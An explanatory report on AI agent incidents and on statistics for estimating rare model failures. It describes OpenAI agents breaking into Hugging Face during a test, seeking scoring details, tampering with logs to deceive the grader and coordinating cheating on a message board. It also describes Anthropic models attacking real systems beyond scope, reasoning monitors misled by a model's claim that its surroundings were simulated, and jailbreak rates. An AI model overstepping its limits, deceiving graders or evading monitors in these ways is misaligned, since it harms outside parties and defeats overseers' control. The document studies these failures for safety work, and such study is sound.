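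OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR thinks they mainly sought information about how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce every flag, but they had also read that a grader would check how they got it. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, so the two motives overlapped heavily. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the break-in as an effort to cover up cheating, which fits METR's reading. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions to deceive the grader, though METR saw only small trials of this and little sign that the agents were hiding their actions from people. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents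 could have passed the test days before they broke into Hugging Face, and the attack did not raise their scores.

Some of METR's counts are more reliable than others. The investigators had six days and far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. The number of messages comes fairly directly from stored records, so it is unlikely to be badly wrong. The finding that almost no agent considered telling a human is less certain because it depends on the model's judgement of what it read.

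### The effect of production safeguards

Both companies had switched off some of their safeguards for these tests. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared a bare research set-up with the one its customers get, which includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). OpenAI found that the model's propensity to compromise outside infrastructure "can drop over 100x" in the customer set-up.

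This is the most encouraging result from either investigation, because it suggests that ordinary instructions, such as telling the agent to stay within bounds, can greatly reduce the behaviour. However, it is unclear how often the drop is that large, and the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. The number of agents that still misbehave also depends on the starting rate. If 10% misbehaved in the bare set-up, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 1,000, or about 20 in a batch of 20,000. That could still matter, because a single agent started the message board that some 1,200 eventually used, although fewer would presumably have joined under production instructions.

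OpenAI also found that its current monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitors had not been running on these tests. However, a known incident is easier to catch in old records than a new one is as it happens, and in June a correct alert was not enough to stop a run.

Anthropic did a similar exercise with mixed results. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 and its new live monitors would each have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. A separate check on risky actions by coding agents would have blocked two of the three. Another new set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors also treated this as true. A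 monitor that relies more on a model's own explanation will fail more often when that explanation is wrong.

### Operational error or misalignment

People have interpreted these incidents in two ways. Some think staff put a capable system in a badly built test and it did roughly what the test required. Others think the models were misaligned, meaning they were disposed to act against their developers' intentions. The difference matters for deployment because a misaligned model would keep that disposition after release. If the test environment was at fault, the company can repair it, and the repair provides little evidence about the released product.

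Good evidence supports the operational reading in Anthropic's case, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out." The prompt gave Claude false information, and the exercise itself instructed it to attack. Such exercises normally include realistic details, so a target that looks real may not be. Anthropic thinks the models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide evidence.

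The evidence for misalignment comes from Anthropic's investigation beyond the models' own statements. In July it had largely accepted what the models said they believed, which it later regretted. By September it had identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Opus 4.7 was reckless even if everything in its reasoning is accepted, because it attacked a company it had recognised as real without finding out whether it was allowed to.

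Operational error is a weaker explanation in OpenAI's case. The agents defeated the isolation themselves, and they often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI that pursues its task in ways nobody intended. Operational errors still contributed a great deal, including the unmonitored tests and the failure to act firmly enough on the June alert.

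OpenAI accepts that the behaviour was misaligned, but describes the setting as an "outlier scenario" in which several rare things coincided. That description is hard to reconcile with its own findings. Impossible tasks made up as much as a fifth of the test, and OpenAI says it cannot ensure that every training task is solvable either. Developers now sell agents that can do long runs. Agents had also built a message board in May, weeks before the one in July. The scale of the attack was unusual, but each of the conditions behind it seems fairly ordinary.

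Both readings are partly right, because neither the faulty environments nor the models' dispositions would have been enough alone. But the disposition deserves more weight in a decision about releasing a model, because customers will also misconfigure environments and set impossible tasks. They will rarely ask an agent to hack anything, which is why Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. This should lower the estimate of how often a release would lead to something similar.

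### Tests built to provoke the behaviour

One run in about 23,500 is a low rate (the next section discusses its precision), but designed tests produce much higher rates. Anthropic replicated the situation Mythos 5 had been in, a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In the replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in roughly 30%.

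The search of old records gives the rate at which the model oversteps its limits across all runs, most of which probably never gave it an occasion to do so. The replica gives the rate when an occasion arises. The overall rate is the replica's rate multiplied by the share of runs that present an occasion. If one run in 20,000 presents an occasion and the model oversteps on 30% of those occasions, it oversteps in about one run in 67,000. If customers' systems are messier and one run in 200 presents an occasion, the same model oversteps in about one run in 670. A developer can measure the model's behaviour on such occasions before release, but has to guess how often customers will create them.

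*Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At those rates, a million episodes would contain about 500 attempts, 100 of them successful. The same model cheated less than its predecessors on tests designed to measure cheating. When instructed not to cheat, it did so in 3.8% of tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6, but even the lower rate would produce many cases at scale.

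Anthropic also built tasks that a model cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, and a situation modelled on part of the Hugging Face attack. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave its sandbox or act against outside parties. The newer models did better, but a 30% rate would still mean about 300 harmful actions in a thousand similar opportunities. Anthropic finds it hard to judge how worrying that rate is because it is unsure about the set-up of its tests.

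These comparisons suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour. Anthropic calls it an outlier on related tests as well. Its researchers searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single cause. The behaviour had not become more common during training, so the training tasks do not seem to have rewarded it directly. More alignment training reduced the behaviour on a test the model had not seen. That is hopeful, but Anthropic cannot explain why Mythos 5 turned out worse than the models before and after it, so it can't be sure that the next model won't have the same problem.

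### How cheating spreads between agents

Most designed tests examine one agent at a time, but the Hugging Face attack depended on hundreds of agents influencing one another. METR found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose rapidly past 90%. Agents also assigned one another work. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, after others argued that the results would help hundreds of their peers.

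These records don't show how much of the cheating the agents caused in one another. Many found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been the agents most inclined to cheat anyway. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, only 25 showed an assignment or division of labour as a reason, and only 21 showed a wish to help the others. The agent that paused and then continued after another's go-ahead is clearer evidence of influence, but it is a single case. Still, a company that tests agents only on their own learns nothing about such influence, and the same agents might fail far more often in a team.

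The simple formula for combining failure rates assumes that agents fail independently. It doesn't apply when agents influence one another, because one agent's failure then makes others more likely.

### When a model suspects a test

METR uses the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI system detecting that it is being tested. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, which makes the measured failure rate too low. In hacking exercises, a model can instead behave worse, because an attack on a simulated company harms nobody. When Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through its replica, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate may therefore be higher than the rate on the real internet.

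Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test runs and 5% of real ones. If it exceeds its limits in 2% of the runs where it is suspicious and 10% of the others, the rate will be 3.6% in testing and 9.6% in real use. If the 2% and 10% are swapped, the rate will be 8.4% in testing and 2.4% in real use.

A model's statements about being tested are evidence, but they are a poor basis for deciding which runs to count. Leaving out every run in which the model called its surroundings fake would have excluded the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Its statements about its beliefs also shifted with circumstances. It was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes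 more confident than its internal state.

The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's replica is hard to interpret for the same reason. A newer model may attack more freely if it recognises that the exercise is simulated and nobody can be hurt, or hold back if it suspects a test of its restraint. The real improvement could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured fall, and Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world.

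More realistic tests would help, but developers also have to think of the right situations to test. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has now added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain. In the system card for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing its increased uncertainty after these incidents.

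## Estimating failure rates too small to see in testing

Ratings such as "low" and "very low" are hard to compare with a numerical limit on risk, so a developer with such a limit needs a failure rate. For common failures, the developer can run the model many times and count the failures. But if a failure happens less than once in a million queries, the count will usually be zero, and the developer has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

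### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* independent queries, each with the same unknown chance *p* of failure, and sees no failures. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean test would take a lot of luck, so the tester can rule out large values. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a test of this length would come out clean only one time in twenty:

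(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model answers *n* independent test queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. To support a claim that the model fails less than once in a million queries, a tester needs about three million queries without a failure, or about 4.6 million for 99% confidence. With exactly one failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 4.7 million queries in total to support the same claim.

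A large developer can run three million test queries, but the rates that matter for severe failures are much lower than that many queries can detect. The developer in the earlier example, with a billion queries a year, needed a severe-failure rate of about one in a hundred billion. Supporting a claim that the rate is that low would take 300 billion queries without a severe failure, which is 300 years of the developer's traffic.

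The rule also assumes that the tester would notice any failure. Medical researchers use the rule for drug side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them before trusting a report of none. If the person or program grading a model's answers misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. A grader that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 will raise about 300 false alarms in three million queries, and someone has to review each one.

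### What Anthropic's six runs show

When a test finds failures, a tester can estimate a range for the failure rate. Anthropic's six intrusions in 141,006 runs come to 4.3 per 100,000. If such events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the expected count then runs from 2.2, at which six or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 13.1, at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 141,006 gives a rate of roughly 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000.

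By the same calculation, Anthropic's counts for its filters could not establish that the newest design was harder to break. That design had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is compatible with a rate of 0.13 to 28 per million. The older pair had 13 in 695,000, which is compatible with 10 to 32 per million, so the ranges overlap heavily.

An interval of this kind accounts only for chance. For several reasons, Anthropic's interval does not give the rate at which a released Claude breaks into other people's computers.

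Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so they were not independent. Counting exercises instead of runs leaves three events and widens the interval to 0.44–6.2 per 100,000. This interval is still not quite right, because the denominator should also be the number of different exercises, which Anthropic's post does not give.

The number of runs may also be the wrong denominator. Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but doesn't say how many had an open connection. If all of them did, the rate is one in 23,500. If only 14,000 did, the rate among those is about one in 2,300, and the remaining runs are not evidence of what Claude does with an open connection.

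Finally, these were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so the rate is probably higher than it would be among customers. However, the first search missed one run and may have missed others, which would make the measured rate too low. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so a developer cannot correct for them. The six runs are good evidence that the behaviour happens often enough to find in a large set of hacking tests, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere.

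### Why testing alone runs out

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Seeing the first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

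Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement so far. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less.

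They did find an exception, in which the expected test time falls to about 16 months because the system handles only one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. Language models share some of this advantage, because a developer can test thousands of copies at once without exposing users to failures. But the released model also runs as thousands of copies, so it soon handles more queries in use than it did in testing.

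Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will keep going. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For someone who starts with no idea of the rate, the chance that the program survives a further time *t* is

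*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. By the same formula, after three million queries without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next three million will also be free of failures, and about a 0.3% chance that the next billion will be.

A developer may believe before testing that a model is less likely to fail than an arbitrary program, because a team with a good record trained it with care. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that prior belief. In their example, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must already believe this before the test begins.

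A good record gives less support than it seems to for a belief that the risk is very low. If all *n* past projects succeeded, a person with no prior opinion would estimate the chance that the next one succeeds as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer with ten releases and no severe failure could therefore put the risk of a severe failure in the eleventh at one in twelve. To lower that estimate to one in ten thousand, the developer would need almost 10,000 releases without a severe failure. Littlewood and Strigini think even this calculation is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

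These results have held up well. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers allow much longer tests, but the weak point then becomes whether the testing equipment can be trusted. They also argue that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and they reject the single limit that others had attributed to them. A very low rate is easier to demonstrate for a simple reactor shutdown program than for an air traffic network. By that standard, a general-purpose language model is close to the hardest possible case.

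### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures discards information about how likely each request was to produce one. A model might answer one harmful request once in every hundred attempts and another never, but a tester who tries each once will probably see two refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference in probability to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

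The first step is to estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a test set, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. The most direct way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour appears. The next step is to measure how quickly the highest of these probabilities rise as the test set grows. Let Q(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. If a released model receives 100,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability among them should be about Q(100,000), and the aim is to estimate that value from a much smaller test set.

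To do so, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests how the highest scores should behave. The largest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, if S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ, its logarithm falls along a straight line at the top end:

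ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

By definition, a share 1/*n* of queries scores above the level for *n*, so ln S is −ln *n* there. Solving for the score gives

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper prints *b* with the opposite sign, which appears to be a slip.) They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set, put in the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability:

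Q(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

This means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase should shrink it to about 2.7, and the next to about 1.8. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although a tester who asked each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen it.

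For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological dangers. To save computing, they measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. The table gives each method's typical error as a multiple, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

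| Quantity forecast | Fit to the highest scores | Fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure across all queries | 19 | 330 |

The new method is much better than the baseline but still rough. Its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the typical error was a factor of 47 even with 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of those misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average error was less than two percentage points. But the difference between one in a million and one in a billion matters to a developer serving a billion queries. About a third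 of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

The results were better in two other experiments. In a smaller one, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word, and the typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. They also gave a Claude model up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made that answer more likely than not. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does.

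They think the method would extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because their experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and the line is fitted to ten points. When they used the forecasts to decide which model should do their red-teaming, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the growing error suggests that the relationship isn't a straight line.

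Elicitation probabilities are harder to estimate in practice for agents, because each task must be run many times and a single run can be long. If one run takes ten hours, running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times takes a million hours of computing, and a probability below one in a hundred will often still be estimated as zero.

### Making rare behaviour cheaper to sample

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how many harmful answers a single try can miss. They put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on one try, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

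Their shortcut is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves much more often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. If *q*(*x*) is the chance that the unsafe version gives answer *x*, *p*(*x*) is the chance that the original does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from *k* answers is

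(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the tested model to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary repeated sampling.

The estimates could be checked only against 10,000 ordinary samples, so there is good evidence for them down to about one in 10,000 and little evidence below that. Some of the reported probabilities are as low as five in a trillion, and nobody has confirmed those. The method also requires the model's weights, which most outside testers of closed models don't have.

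The unsafe version may also misbehave in different ways from the original. If it never produces a kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, the estimate will omit that kind and be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the samples.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how serious this is. Their benchmark, published in November 2026, compares ways of drawing realistic examples of a rare behaviour. The ideal is to draw from the model's own answers, restricted to those that show the behaviour. If S is the set of such answers and *p*(S) their total probability, each answer *y* in S should appear with probability

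*p*(*y*)/*p*(S)

and every other answer should never appear. To know what the ideal looks like, the researchers generated a billion short responses from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 ordinary prompts. They searched the responses for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing or slipping into Chinese. From these they built 21 tasks, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

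They scored each method on how much computing it needed, how much of the true range of examples it covered, and how realistic its examples were. No method was accurate while using little computing. Writing a special prompt or altering the model's activations needed little computing, but stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. In one swearing task, the model with altered activations produced near-gibberish containing swear words, whereas the original model's examples were normal sentences. Training a copy of the model on genuine examples eventually worked better, but needed about a million runs to catch up with the other two methods. A million ordinary runs would contain about ten examples of a one-in-100,000 behaviour, so training a copy saves little computing.

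Xun and colleagues' results weaken the case for importance sampling but do not refute it. Angell and colleagues studied refusals, which researchers already know how to switch off cleanly, but in *PosteriorBench* altering activations worked far better for some behaviours than for others. The methods that use little compute were also inaccurate on two models with around 30 billion parameters. Every method did worse than on the main tasks when tested on two behaviours that only another language model could recognise, one of which was encouraging suicide. Severe failures probably resemble those two behaviours more than they resemble swearing.

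### Bounding the harm of a single action

All the methods so far estimate how often a model fails across many queries. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* calls such tests "spot checks" and proposes evaluating each action just before the system takes it. A guardrail would compute an upper limit on the probability that the action causes harm and block the action if the limit is too high.

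*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematics. It describes a committee whose members each hold a different theory of how the world works. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote is risky because the member who is right may be in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but some members hold absurd theories and would forbid everything. So the guardrail uses the prediction of the most worried member whose theory is still plausible given the evidence.

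A theory's plausibility is its posterior probability, which is proportional to how believable it was beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the data. The simplest bound assumes that data arrive independently from an unchanging source. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm. Once there are enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory's prediction, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

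A second bound drops the assumption of an unchanging source. The guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and all those above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory kept

provided that α is less than δ multiplied by the prior probability of the true theory. That condition is demanding. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million and the developer wants 99% confidence, α has to be below one in a hundred million. The guardrail then has to listen to some very implausible theories, and a few of them will predict disaster from harmless actions.

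Bengio and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, learning which ones gave the highest rewards, and it "died" if a reward was too high. The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α close to one, the guardrail rejected little and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let the agent die often when it allowed a 10% risk of death per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% chance of death. The risk allowed per action therefore has to be far lower than the risk a developer would accept for a whole run.

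The toy world had 1,024 possible theories and a precise definition of harm. For a real agent, nobody can list the theories or compute their probabilities exactly. A neural network would have to approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. The bound also fails if the true theory is not among those considered. For now this is a research programme, but it aims to judge whether a particular action is safe enough to take, which testing in advance does not do.

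### When attackers, models or uses change

Statistical tests and forecasts describe the queries, the model and the setting that produced the data. Attackers depart from those conditions most directly, because they choose their queries to cause failures. Suppose one query in a million gets a harmful answer half the time and all the others never do. Among ordinary users, the failure rate is one in two million. An attacker who finds that query needs two tries on average to get a harmful answer, and can share the query with others.

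Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to Anthropic's two-stage filters without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the success rate would be below about one in 190,000, yet other experts found universal jailbreaks. The rule doesn't apply to people who learn from each refusal, because their attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their forecasts to attackers who don't adapt.

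Ordinary users also find weak spots in the safeguards by accident. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, rewording raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from the reworded request by a factor of about 200,000.

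Earlier test results may no longer apply once a developer changes the model, even if the change is meant to improve safety. Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Strictly, then, the count of clean queries restarts at zero after each round of training. Developers can argue that a new model is much like the last one, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs, and Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse than the models before and after it. The drop in attacks under OpenAI's customer set-up suggests that the software around the model matters too.

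Changes in use can raise a model's failure rate even if the model stays the same. If only one kind of query ever fails, and its share of all queries grows from 1% to 20%, the overall failure rate rises twentyfold. A developer can reduce the resulting error in its estimate by drawing test queries from recent use or from a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but not for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Bengio and colleagues' second bound allows for changing conditions, as long as one of the theories on the list predicted the change.

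Data from use come from the current model and its current users. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability seen since release and using it to forecast how much longer the release can continue at low risk. A developer can also release a model gradually and watch for failures. But for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that, after any number of queries without a failure, there is an even chance of seeing the first one before the total doubles. Gradual release is a reasonable way to learn about failures the developer can tolerate. To learn about severe ones, the developer has to count milder failures and near misses, then estimate how often one of them would turn into a disaster.

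## Combining several safeguards, and errors in the estimate itself

No single guardrail is nearly reliable enough against severe failures, so developers use several and count on at least one of them working. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. Suppose a filter, a permission system and a monitor each miss one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but if they always failed in the same cases, the chance would still be 10%, the same as with one technique.

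Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Suppose one condition, such as a configuration error, disables the filter, the permission system and the monitor 5% of the time, and they are independent the rest of the time. The combined miss rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The combined failure rate is 5.1%, about fifty times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently, and the shared condition accounts for 98% of it. Cutting each safeguard's own failure rate to a tenth would lower the combined rate only to 5.0%, while halving the probability of the shared condition would lower it to 2.6%.

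A developer who tested each safeguard separately would not discover this. Each safeguard would miss 14.5% of harmful actions (the 5% that all three miss, plus a tenth of the remaining 95%). Multiplying the three rates would give a combined miss rate of 0.3%, but the true rate is about 5.1%, roughly 17 times as high.

### How engineers model common causes

A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once. In its risk handbook for nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes several ways to model it. The simplest is the beta factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. If each of three components fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all three fail is

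((1 − β)*Q*)³ + β*Q*

With *Q* at 10% and β also at 10%, this comes to about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent components.

The NRC's reactor models use alpha factors, which also allow for causes that disable two components out of three. Analysts calculate these factors by counting how many past failures disabled one component, two, or all three. That takes years of data on similar pumps and generators. AI guardrails change every few months, so a comparable record would be hard to build. According to the handbook, the beta factor is still useful where data are scarce, but a developer would have to guess β.

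Even without a number for β, engineers can look for what the components share. The NRC lists shared factors such as design or manufacturer, maintenance, environment and conditions of service. Using different types of equipment helps only partly, because they can still share a weakness. In 1998, both the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant had failures because they used similar packing. In software, every copy of a program contains the same bugs. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) covers hidden design defects of this kind in reactors' digital controls.

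In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) notes that several monitors at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, detect different signs of trouble but may all depend on the same equipment to dump the beam. Likewise, an AI developer's monitors may all send their alerts to the same on-call staff. If those staff let a run continue, as OpenAI's did in June, a second alert may not help.

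### What AI safeguards have in common

The most obvious common cause is using similar models as both the agent and its checker, or as several checkers. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) showed 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a production database, to several language models acting as judges and to a program with 174 fixed rules. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both models would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but the overlap was 5.2%. The rule program missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% of actions got past both it and one of the Claude models, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

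So the second judge halved the misses, but a second independent layer would have cut them much further. Judges from different companies did little better. Some actions may be hard for any language model to recognise as dangerous, and Yang could not determine how much of the overlap in misses came from this. Yang also found that a safeguard's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds to the others. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule program's misses by 20%, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

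These results don't show that a list of rules is enough, because the rule program missed 53% of the actions in a set it was not designed for. Also, nobody was trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker could word an action to avoid every rule and mislead the judges, so the joint miss rate under attack could be far higher.

A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps explain why changing the company behind the checker makes so little difference. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that two models accept a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

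*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates at a correlation of 0.36 would reduce that share to 2.0%. In the measurements, pairing models from different families made shared errors slightly rarer with one method of reading the models' activations and slightly more common with another.

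Using better models may improve a combination of safeguards less than their individual error rates suggest, because their remaining errors tend to coincide more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend as capability rises. Adding judges also has limited value. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

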